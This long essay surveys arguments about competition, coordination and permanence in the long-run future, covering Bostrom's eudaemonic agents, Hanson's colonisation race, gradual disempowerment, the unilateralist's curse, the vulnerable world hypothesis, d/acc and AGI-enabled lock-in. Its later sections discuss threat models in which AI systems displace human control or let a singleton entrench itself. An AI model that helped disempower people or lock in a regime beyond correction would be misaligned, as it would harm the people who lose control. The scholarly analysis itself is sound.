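He also considers a more hopeful possibility. Many seemingly useless displays, such as dancing or the peacock's tail, advertise hidden qualities, and future minds might need such displays too. But many of them serve sexual selection, and uploads may not reproduce sexually. Uploads could also hire auditors to inspect one another directly, as lenders today check bank statements rather than the borrower's watch. Such displays also need not be worth having. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

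Eudaemonic agents could lose by dying out, or their share of the world's resources could shrink towards zero even if their numbers didn't fall. Bostrom thinks either outcome would be a disaster, because others would have used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Bostrom's remedy is to change which types of agent succeed. Preventing non-eudaemonic types from arising would require a static society without experiment or personal growth, and some people alive today would already choose to become non-eudaemonic. A government could instead tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, while leaving useful and harmless machines alone. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic minds without such intervention. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might steal from others or buy favourable laws. Eudaemonic agents might gradually change their own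 preferences. And if millions of people want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, each has an incentive to let the others pay for it.

A country that adopted these taxes alone would grow more slowly than countries without them, and selection would then operate between countries instead of within them. Governments that foresaw this might abandon the policy long before anyone overtook them. Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents might survive a general war by joining the winning side. He says that if the winners could bind themselves permanently to their allies, they would in effect have formed a singleton, after a great deal of waste.

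Bostrom leaves the claim about the handicap open, writing that we have "no strong reason either for or against" it. Mental modules might work well only with others made to fit them, in which case whole minds much like ours could be the most efficient kind. The argument is therefore conditional, and he treats it as a reason to be agnostic about where evolution leads.

### The arithmetic of selection

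Whether any of this matters soon depends on how large the handicap is. Suppose two types both grow exponentially and one grows faster by *s* a year. If the faster type starts with a share $p_0$ of the total, its share *p* after *t* years satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{st}$$

and it reaches half of the total after

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For a type that starts at 1%, the logarithm is about 4.6. The type reaches 50% in about 4,600 years if its advantage is 0.1 percentage points a year, and in about 460 years if its advantage is one point a year. Going from 50% to 99% takes just as long.

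Very small sacrifices can produce these advantages. Suppose capital earns 5% a year, and one group reinvests 20% of its income while another reinvests 22%. Their wealth grows by 1% and 1.1% a year. The second group spends only two pence less of each pound it earns, and this alone will eventually make it dominant. A 2% tax on its income would cancel the advantage if the group paid it entirely out of reinvestment, so Bostrom's remedy could be light. But a country without the tax would then have the same 0.1-point lead in annual growth over the country that levied it.

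A small advantage is also easy to cancel by accident. If one in a thousand members of the faster type adopted the slower type's tastes each year, and nobody moved the other way, the faster type would never spread with a lead of 0.1 points. If one in two thousand did so, its share would level off at half. Over 4,600 years people change their religion, language and form of government many times, and a slight difference in thrift seems unlikely to survive all of that. Assadi similarly argues that institutions suited to one level of technology have no time to take over before the next arrives, so modern life gives a poor idea of how strong selection could be if technology stopped changing.

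Uploads would be different because they could copy themselves quickly and without error. If one type doubled every ten days and another every eleven, the faster one would grow from 1% of the population to half in about two years. The case for urgency therefore depends much more on minds that can copy themselves than on ordinary economic competition between people.

### A race for empty space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled how selection would act on settlers spreading between the stars. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows a colony, and launches new seeds at oases further out. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed ones. The model assumes that settlers differ in their values, that each colony acts independently, and that the process goes on long enough for selection to determine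 which settlers are at the front.

Let *R* be the resources a colony can spend on seeds, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. The expected number of surviving seeds per colony, before allowing for oases that others have already taken, is

$$G = \frac{R}{CA}$$

If each hop covers distance *x* and takes time *T*, including the time spent growing at the oasis, the leading edge moves at the largest value of *x/T* for which *G* is at least 1.

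Suppose a colony at the front can launch a thousand seeds and one in five hundred survives, so that *G* is 2. Its descendants could launch a little earlier or fly a little further and lose more seeds, yet still keep up their numbers while pulling ahead of everyone else. Selection favours those who do, until on average only one seed from each colony survives. The settlers at the front have then given up all growth in numbers for speed. They would also sacrifice almost anything for tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is constant along the way and an ordinary seed has one chance in a trillion of arriving, halving the risk at each point raises that chance to one in a million.

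Such a future can arise in this model without anyone wanting it. Settlers who stop to do something else fall behind, so only those who behave this way remain at the frontier. Despite the paper's title, the model allows large regions behind the frontier to contain plenty of unused resources, with the few stragglers hurrying to catch up.

The result depends on a lack of property rights and coordination. Hanson (2008) himself says that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The result also depends on the number of hops. *Space races*, a paper on the fast settlement of the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and might lead to different strategies. Selection would have far less opportunity to shape a civilisation that launched directly at distant galaxies.

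Agents with good values might also compete as hard as everyone else, expanding at full speed and postponing whatever they care about until they are safe from attack. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. It works well against Hanson's frontier, since a civilisation that cares about the next billion years loses little by waiting. It does not work where the valuable trait is itself the handicap. For example, an upload that gave up consciousness in order to compete could not enjoy anything after it had won.

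In *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether agents with good values could hold their own in the long run against rivals who care only about expanding. He assumes, in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, that a good future needs people who care about good things to have at least a decent share of power. Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that markets make people better off even when buyers and sellers are selfish. But they concede that this argument measures welfare by whether people get what they prefer, and that it may fail if welfare is something else, such as pleasure or friendship. The Mindless Outsourcers are an awkward case for this argument. Their economy could be perfectly efficient and still be worth nothing, because it would contain nobody whose welfare counted.

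### What could stop the process

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made these ideas popular beyond academic philosophy. He took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for any competition in which people must sacrifice what they value or lose to those who do. In one example, rats on an island have time for art while food is plentiful. Once the population has filled the island, rats that give up art to gather more food replace the artists. Alexander's solution is a "gardener", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to stop such competition. *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a transcribed conversation about the essay, raises the objection that even the gardener might face selection again if it met a rival from another galaxy.

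Assadi argues that a singleton is not the only possible way to prevent an "evolutionary future", which he defines as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He names three conditions that could prevent it. A world government could ban profitable but unwanted practices, independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to do the same, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors.

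The fishers of Alanya in Turkey show that coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along one place each day. They enforced these rules themselves. States have also coordinated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Treaties enforced by machines would require each side to trust the software, and a programming contest in 2015 suggests how hard that would be. Contestants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked sound but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a state could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

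The sea defended the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands until farmers had ships that could reach them. The expansion of the universe may similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another in tens of billions of years.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

$$P(\text{evolutionary}) \ge P(\text{no } W)\,P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } W)\,P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } M)$$

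*W* stands for world government, *M* for strong multilateral coordination and *D* for strong defensive advantage. Someone who puts the probabilities that each is absent, taken in turn, at 60%, 70% and 50% gets at least 21%. To get below 1%, they must be about 80% sure that each condition will hold, again taken in turn, or 99% sure of one of them. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and he recommends no particular figures. He leaves aside the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first.

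The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, and that assumes Bostrom's open premise in another form. Competition might happen to favour things that most people want. Assadi also leaves it to others to decide whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

His list conflicts less than it seems to with Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Strong enough coordination would therefore satisfy both of them. They differ about defence. Secure borders would protect eudaemonic societies from conquest, but Bostrom would still count the unclaimed resources that faster rivals reached first as a loss. Whether someone prefers a singleton to well-defended independence may depend on how much they mind losing those resources.

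### Gradual disempowerment and redistribution

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to the nearer future, and to institutions instead of minds. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they could not function without people. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so firms need people as both workers and customers. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

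If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that hands decisions to AI. The winners can use some of their profits to lobby for laws that favour further automation, and a state funded by taxes from AI has little reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their civilisation in this way without any AI system plotting to seize power. People might remain comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse case, they could not afford land, energy or food because AI systems would outbid them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

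Goldstein and Salib reply that if most people lost their wages, a large majority would want redistribution to avoid starving, and democracies respond to majorities. People who received money from the state would still be customers, so their wishes would continue to guide production even if machines did all the work. They also doubt that wages must collapse. If AI systems have more valuable work than they can do, people could earn a good living doing the rest, provided AI does not need the same scarce resources that keep people alive.

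They think the argument about taxes relies on a misreading of research on "rentier states", such as the oil monarchies of the Gulf. According to Hazem Beblawi, whose work they cite, a rentier state lives on income from abroad that only a few of its people need to work to collect. The state usually owns the oil, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over. Norway has great oil wealth, largely under state control, and its government still answers to the public.

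This is a good reply to the claim that taxes on AI would by themselves make governments indifferent to their citizens. It is less convincing about who could stop paying, because a strike by owners threatens a government only if the government cannot seize the machines and run them without the owners' help. Advanced AI might make it easy to do both. Norway was also already a democracy when it found oil.

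Another difficulty is that Goldstein and Salib mostly consider one country at a time. Imagine that capital in a fully automated economy earns 20% a year. A democracy gives a quarter of this return to its citizens to spend and reinvests the rest, while a dictatorship reinvests everything. The dictatorship grows five percentage points a year faster, and if it starts with 1% of the two countries' combined wealth, it reaches half in about 92 years. Real economies would run into limits on land and energy long before they had grown this fast for a century. But the example shows how redistribution can protect people within a country and still put that country at a disadvantage against others. The country would then need a treaty, a secure defence or a common government to keep redistributing.

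### Too little selection

Competition has also protected people from some mistaken values. Kulveit and colleagues note that customs and ideologies that severely damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. This limited how harmful a culture could become, because it needed living people to carry it on. They fear that this limit will vanish if AI systems can spread an ideology without human followers.

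Hanson thinks the limit has already weakened, and he now considers too little selection among cultures the greater danger. He calls this problem cultural drift. When the world had many separate cultures, war, famine and disease often destroyed those with harmful customs. Today educated people in most countries share much of a single culture, peace and wealth let almost every society survive, and customs change quickly. Values can then drift far from what would sustain a society before anyone notices. His main example is the fall in birth rates to below replacement level across most of the rich world.

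Drift of this kind can work much faster than slight differences in growth. If women have 1.4 children on average and 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and the fifth is about 13% of the original. However, this process partly corrects itself, because some religious groups still have large families. The Hutterites, whom Bostrom mentions, averaged nine children per woman. Such groups would eventually replace the cultures that dwindled, and Hanson expects something like this if nothing else changes. That would not necessarily be an improvement, since a high birth rate is no evidence that a culture is right about anything else.

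Hanson fears that societies will lose the ability to sustain themselves, while Bostrom fears that they will survive by giving up what made them valuable. A singleton could address Bostrom's worry but would probably make Hanson's worse, because it would remove the last outside competitors. Assadi cites Hanson's suggestion that a world government might "rot", as firms, legal systems and old software seem to do. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, one participant likewise argues that only competition keeps large organisations functional. A commenter replies that the United States government owes its stability mostly to domestic politics and would hardly change if no other country could compete with it.

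The participant who feared decay suggests a compromise in which a coordinating body sits above smaller states that compete fiercely in business, culture and sport. The body could let badly run states lose people and money, while banning or taxing the contests that destroy what people value. But each time a state fell behind, the body would have to judge whether that state was badly run or was held back by something worth keeping.

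## Which mistakes can trial and error not survive?

A world of states that compete in business and culture can survive many failures, because a badly run state mostly harms itself. But some mistakes also harm other states. If a laboratory in one country released an engineered plague, its neighbours could not watch the result and choose differently, because they would be infected too. Trial and error also fails when people survive a mistake and learn from it but cannot act on the lesson. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, so it would have happened if any one of them had thought it a good idea.

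### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits to illustrate a problem that gets worse as the number of independent actors grows. It arises when several actors all want what is best for everyone, each could do something that affects everyone, and each relies on its own estimate of the effects. Some will estimate too high and others too low, and whoever has the most favourable estimate acts, even if the rest are cautious. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

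If each of *N* actors independently mistakes a harmful act for a beneficial one with probability *p*, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose ten governments could each release something harmful, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it and releasing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a simple model in which an actor's estimate is the true value *V*\* plus a random error. This gives *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. As a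 group grows, the average of its members' estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, tends to move further above it.

Independence protected the ten societies in the earlier example because a healthy one nearly always remained. Here a single failure harms everyone, so independence increases the risk. If all ten governments shared one judgement, the chance of release would be 5%.

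As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The obvious first step is to share evidence and talk. But people often still disagree when they have the same facts, and sharing them can itself be dangerous. If scientists accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, for example, they could not safely consult everyone who might publish the discovery.

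An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one worked example, the act's true value is as likely to be positive as negative, and both the true value and the actors' errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

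Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may act, the chance of release in the example of ten falls from 40% to 5%. Under a majority vote, six of the ten would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about three in a million if their errors are independent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year.

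None of this requires a singleton, but it requires everyone who could act to comply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations able to alter the climate. Four agree to accept a majority vote, but the fifth wants to vote and will go ahead whatever the result. It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to carry out a project can vote, the result tilts towards enthusiasts, because the vote leaves out everyone who never acquired the means because they thought the project unwise.

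The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a problem of collective action for all kinds of agents, because agents who know how fallible they are will act more cautiously. This is true of the actors who wait for an estimate above 1. It is less reassuring about real governments, which would have to know how many others could act and how those others were likely to reason.

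A more serious objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might well be no better off if people had always followed their principle, since dissidents and mavericks started much of what we now call progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against the principle on this admission. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier scholars were often too deferential to authority, so the curse may have offset an opposite bias.

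But most of the famous dissidents did things that others could later answer or reverse. A government can rebut a leaked document, and scientists can abandon a mistaken theory. The dissidents' record is good evidence for letting people publish and experiment freely where mistakes are recoverable, but it includes few cases like the rabbits, so it is little help in deciding whether individuals should be free to release self-spreading organisms.

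Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite bias, toward inaction. If ten states must all ratify a useful treaty, and each independently has a 0.05 probability of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails about 40% of the time. In the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution alone.

### One approval or two

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this choice between too many bad projects and too few good ones in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways of organising fallible judges. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two judges approves it. In a "hierarchy", both must approve.

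Suppose each judge approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. A polyarchy rejects a project only if both judges do, so it passes 1 − 0.2², or 96%, of good projects and 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of bad ones. A hierarchy passes 0.8², or 64%, of good projects and 0.3², or 9%, of bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, a good one is worth 1 and a bad one costs *c*, the average value of a proposal is

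$$V_{poly} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.96 - 0.51c), \qquad V_{hier} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.64 - 0.09c)$$

The two are equal when *c* is 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. Polyarchy does better below that cost and hierarchy does better above it.

The damage a bad project does depends largely on how long it lasts. If it does 0.1 units of damage a year, polyarchy is the better arrangement provided people can notice and undo the mistake within about seven and a half years. If the project continues for fifty years, the damage totals 5 units and polyarchy is ruinous. The best structure therefore depends on how far errors can be undone, and is unlikely to be the same for restaurants and pathogens.

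Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add committees to the comparison and work out how large they should be and how much agreement they should require. The table includes a committee of three that decides by majority, with judges as good as those above. The table gives the total value of one good and one bad proposal, ignoring the cost of the judges' time.

| Rule | Good approved | Bad approved | Value if *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 10 |
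|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 0.91 | 0.45 | −1.59 | −4.14 |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | 0.87 | 0.68 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.19 | −0.26 |

The committee is best when mistakes do moderate damage. When a bad project loses 10, all three rules are worse than banning every project. Requiring a third approval would make the total positive again, at 0.24, but almost half of the good projects would be rejected.

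A singleton with one unchecked ruler is not a hierarchy in this sense. A lone judge approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Both rates are exactly midway between those of the two-judge arrangements, so a lone judge can never beat the better arrangement, except by saving the second judge's time. The protection comes from the second opinion and disappears if the second judge copies the first. Independent states could get the same protection from a treaty that required several of them to approve dangerous projects.

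In principle, a society could use polyarchy for projects whose failure it could recover from and hierarchy for the rest. But it would have to sort the projects beforehand, and it would probably have judged Austin's rabbits harmless.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would follow if a future invention were so dangerous that present institutions could not survive it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

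Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes or solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

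His main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if hardly anybody wanted to destroy a city, somebody in a large population would, and eventually others would too. A disease that could kill billions from a single release would be worse.

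Other black balls would be dangerous even without malicious users. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and billions of people each do a little damage because it saves them money. An invention might also carry a hidden danger that even careful and cooperative people would miss. Before the first nuclear test, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

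### Arms races

Another kind of black ball would give powerful states a reason to use weapons they already had. Bostrom calls his example "safe first strike". Suppose two rivals each put the loss from suffering a nuclear attack at 100, and the loss from launching a successful one at 10, because of fallout and economic damage. If one thinks the other will attack with probability *q*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*q*, so attacking looks better once *q* exceeds 10%. If the victim could retaliate, the loss from launching an attack might be 90, and attacking would look better only above 90%. When retaliation is impossible, a mild suspicion can therefore start a war that neither side wants, especially as each knows the other is making the same calculation.

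From the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could probably have retaliated after a first strike, mainly because their submarines were hard to find. Before then, American plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The submarines may have been less secure than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

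People still disagree about how much luck was involved in avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to one at between one in three and one in two, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. Bostrom wrote in his paper on singletons that arms races waste resources even if they never lead to war. The United States and the Soviet Union built up to 70,000 warheads, and he estimates that disarming could have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

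Races also encourage people to risk accidents. Suppose the makers of the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent machines could similarly force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

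A global authority could end such a race by banning the weapons and inspecting everyone, or by keeping its own arsenal to deter cheating. But changes in technology can sometimes reduce the danger without such an authority, as submarines did by weakening the incentive to strike first.

### Bostrom's case for policing and global governance

Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds them inadequate as general solutions. Halting technology would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy delays a discovery, but others will eventually make it. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help surprisingly little. We don't know whether devastation would take one such person or a hundred thousand, and halving their number helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the chance of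 that is log₁₀2 divided by 5, or about 6%, which is within Bostrom's rough estimate of 5–10%.

He concludes that only two changes would protect civilisation against most black balls. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual or small group from committing an act of mass destruction, and the world would need a reliable way to make states cooperate when the stakes were highest. In principle, one dominant superpower could enforce that cooperation without governing anything else.

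Bostrom illustrates how such policing might work with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. Monitoring the entire world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

The surveillance would need to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. If they all tried and the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but not eight releases of a disease that could each kill billions. With such a disease, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone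 else, so Bostrom thinks some inventions would require both policing and global governance.

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears to set up treaties and surveillance systems, because they take years or decades to establish, while a dangerous discovery could spread online within days. He therefore suggests that states might build the system early and leave most of it switched off.

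### Tyranny and the doubts about black balls

Bostrom himself calls this standby system "turnkey totalitarianism". Surveillance would help despots suppress rebellion, and a captured world government might stay in power permanently. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system, much as both judges in a hierarchy must agree. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. That seems possible, but governments in a panic could also take over the carefully built system.

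He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger. He says the strength of the reason to build these powers is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The historical record is some evidence that black balls are rare, at least among the kinds of invention made so far. No civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, though Bostrom puts this down to luck. Our survival is poor evidence about the risk of extinction, but Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of humanity, which would leave plenty of survivors to record the event. By his own comparison, the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share. Past inventions may be a poor guide to biotechnology, because its products can reproduce.

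The record looks worse for societies that face another civilisation's inventions. Bostrom says that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. European technology destroyed those societies before they could learn from it.

### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* to make the world less vulnerable without putting anyone in charge of it. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to destroy, and choose those that do not concentrate power. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easier, he expects constant danger of catastrophe, or a protector who takes permanent control.

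He rejects the freedom tag because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He suggests that government-funded research may have caused Covid, which remains unproven, and criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to accept that the virus was airborne. He also worries about militaries, because they take frightening risks and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

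Buterin describes a pandemic in 2042 that ends without compulsion. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60% of people wear masks or stay home when they should. Some invented numbers show why that could be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve this to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that reduce the infections they cause by 70%, the number falls to

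$$1.5 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.7) = 0.87$$

and the outbreak shrinks. Four people in ten can ignore the advice entirely. Preventive policing has no such margin, because a handful of people who slip through can be fatal.

Bostrom also supports filters and disease monitoring as part of differential technological development. His version includes slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. He doubts that this can be a complete solution, because attackers may keep the advantage with some weapons, possibly including nuclear weapons, however far technology advances. Defensive measures can also look like preparations for an attack. For example, hardened silos protect a country's missiles, but enough protected missiles could threaten the other side with a first strike.

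Buterin's latest version of the argument, an essay called "Balance of Power" published on 30 December 2025, puts more weight on power itself. CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* reports that the essay recommends spreading technology widely and decentralising control. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* highlights another of his proposals, letting people build products that work with a dominant company's systems without its permission.

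Spreading technology is safe only if the technology is mostly defensive. If fifty actors instead of ten could release something harmful, and each still had a 5% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one would release it would rise from 40% to 92%. Buterin recognises this danger in *d/acc* and criticises people who want to decentralise everything but pay too little attention to defence.

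He also accepts that defence might not be ready in time for superintelligent AI. He would prefer to respond with legal liability. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation, and no one could authorise some chips without authorising the rest.

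This is a narrow central veto, and like most vetoes it could block something by mistake. If each body wrongly withheld its signature one week in a hundred, the chips would stop unnecessarily about three weeks in a hundred. That would be expensive, but the bodies could sign again the following week.

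## How could a singleton make a mistake permanent?

A mistaken veto under Buterin's scheme would last only a week. Many rulers have wanted their decisions to last far longer. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, but it fell after twelve, and most other tyrannies have also ended. Anyone who expects a singleton's mistakes to end too is relying on this record, so it matters what brought those regimes down and whether the same causes could bring down a singleton.

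### What has ended regimes so far

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list four things that can end a regime: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological and social change, and internal revolt. They do not claim that the list is complete, but they think a singleton with advanced AI could remove all four.

A world government would have no foreigners to overthrow it or prompt it to change. The Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

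When a ruler dies, the successor often reverses their policies. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. William MacAskill, who gives this example in his 2025 essay for Forethought, points out that medicine might stop people ageing, and that AI systems would not age. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself.

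New technology changes which values and institutions do well. Farming gathered people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A singleton could forbid new inventions, or it could last until no major technology is left to discover, a point that may eventually come. Even before then, an invention would topple the singleton only if it gave a weak faction enough of an advantage to overtake it. That seems unlikely if the singleton already controls nearly all the world's wealth and weapons.

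Revolts succeed when soldiers and officials join the rebels or stand aside, and occasionally when rebels defeat a loyal army. Machines that reliably obeyed the regime would never join in, and enough of them could defeat any rebels.

In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat", posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or only by luck. He thinks the deaths of rulers mattered most in weakening totalitarianism in the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. To last, a totalitarian regime therefore needs successors who still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to let promising officials learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and officials who see how foreigners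 live may stop believing. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and that the main technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem.

Caplan claimed more bluntly in a later post on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation was not evil enough to keep power, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and survived. Nobody can test this. North Korea, whose ruling family has twice passed power from father to son, fits his account, but a handful of regimes is little evidence about what makes tyranny last.

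Other evidence suggests that ageing matters less. According to Finnveden and colleagues, an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged. The two findings are easier to reconcile because the causes of losing power interact. A ruler who each year has an 8% chance of losing power to rivals, rebels or foreign armies and a 2% chance of dying naturally would reign for about ten years on average. Abolishing natural death would extend the average reign to only twelve and a half years, because the other dangers usually end it first. Abolishing only those other dangers would extend it to fifty years. If both were abolished, nothing in the example would end the reign. Most dictators are like this ruler, but Stalin and Mao had already suppressed their rivals, so natural death was the main danger they had left.

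Past rulers removed one or two of these dangers at a time, and the others still ended their rule. A singleton could be the first regime to remove them all, so the fall of past regimes is less reassuring than it seems.

### Preserving the founders' instructions

Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would be technically feasible for a singleton with AGI to make a mistake permanent. They assume AI that is about as capable and cheap as a human worker, not superintelligence. They argue that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to pursue some goal and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue that goal for at least millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would do this.

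The institution must first preserve a detailed record of its goal. Writing is a poor way to do this. We still have the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought of dilemmas that later technology created. An AGI could spend years discussing hard cases with the founders, and the institution could then store that AGI and consult it about new questions. If human brains could be emulated in software, the institution could store emulations of the founders.

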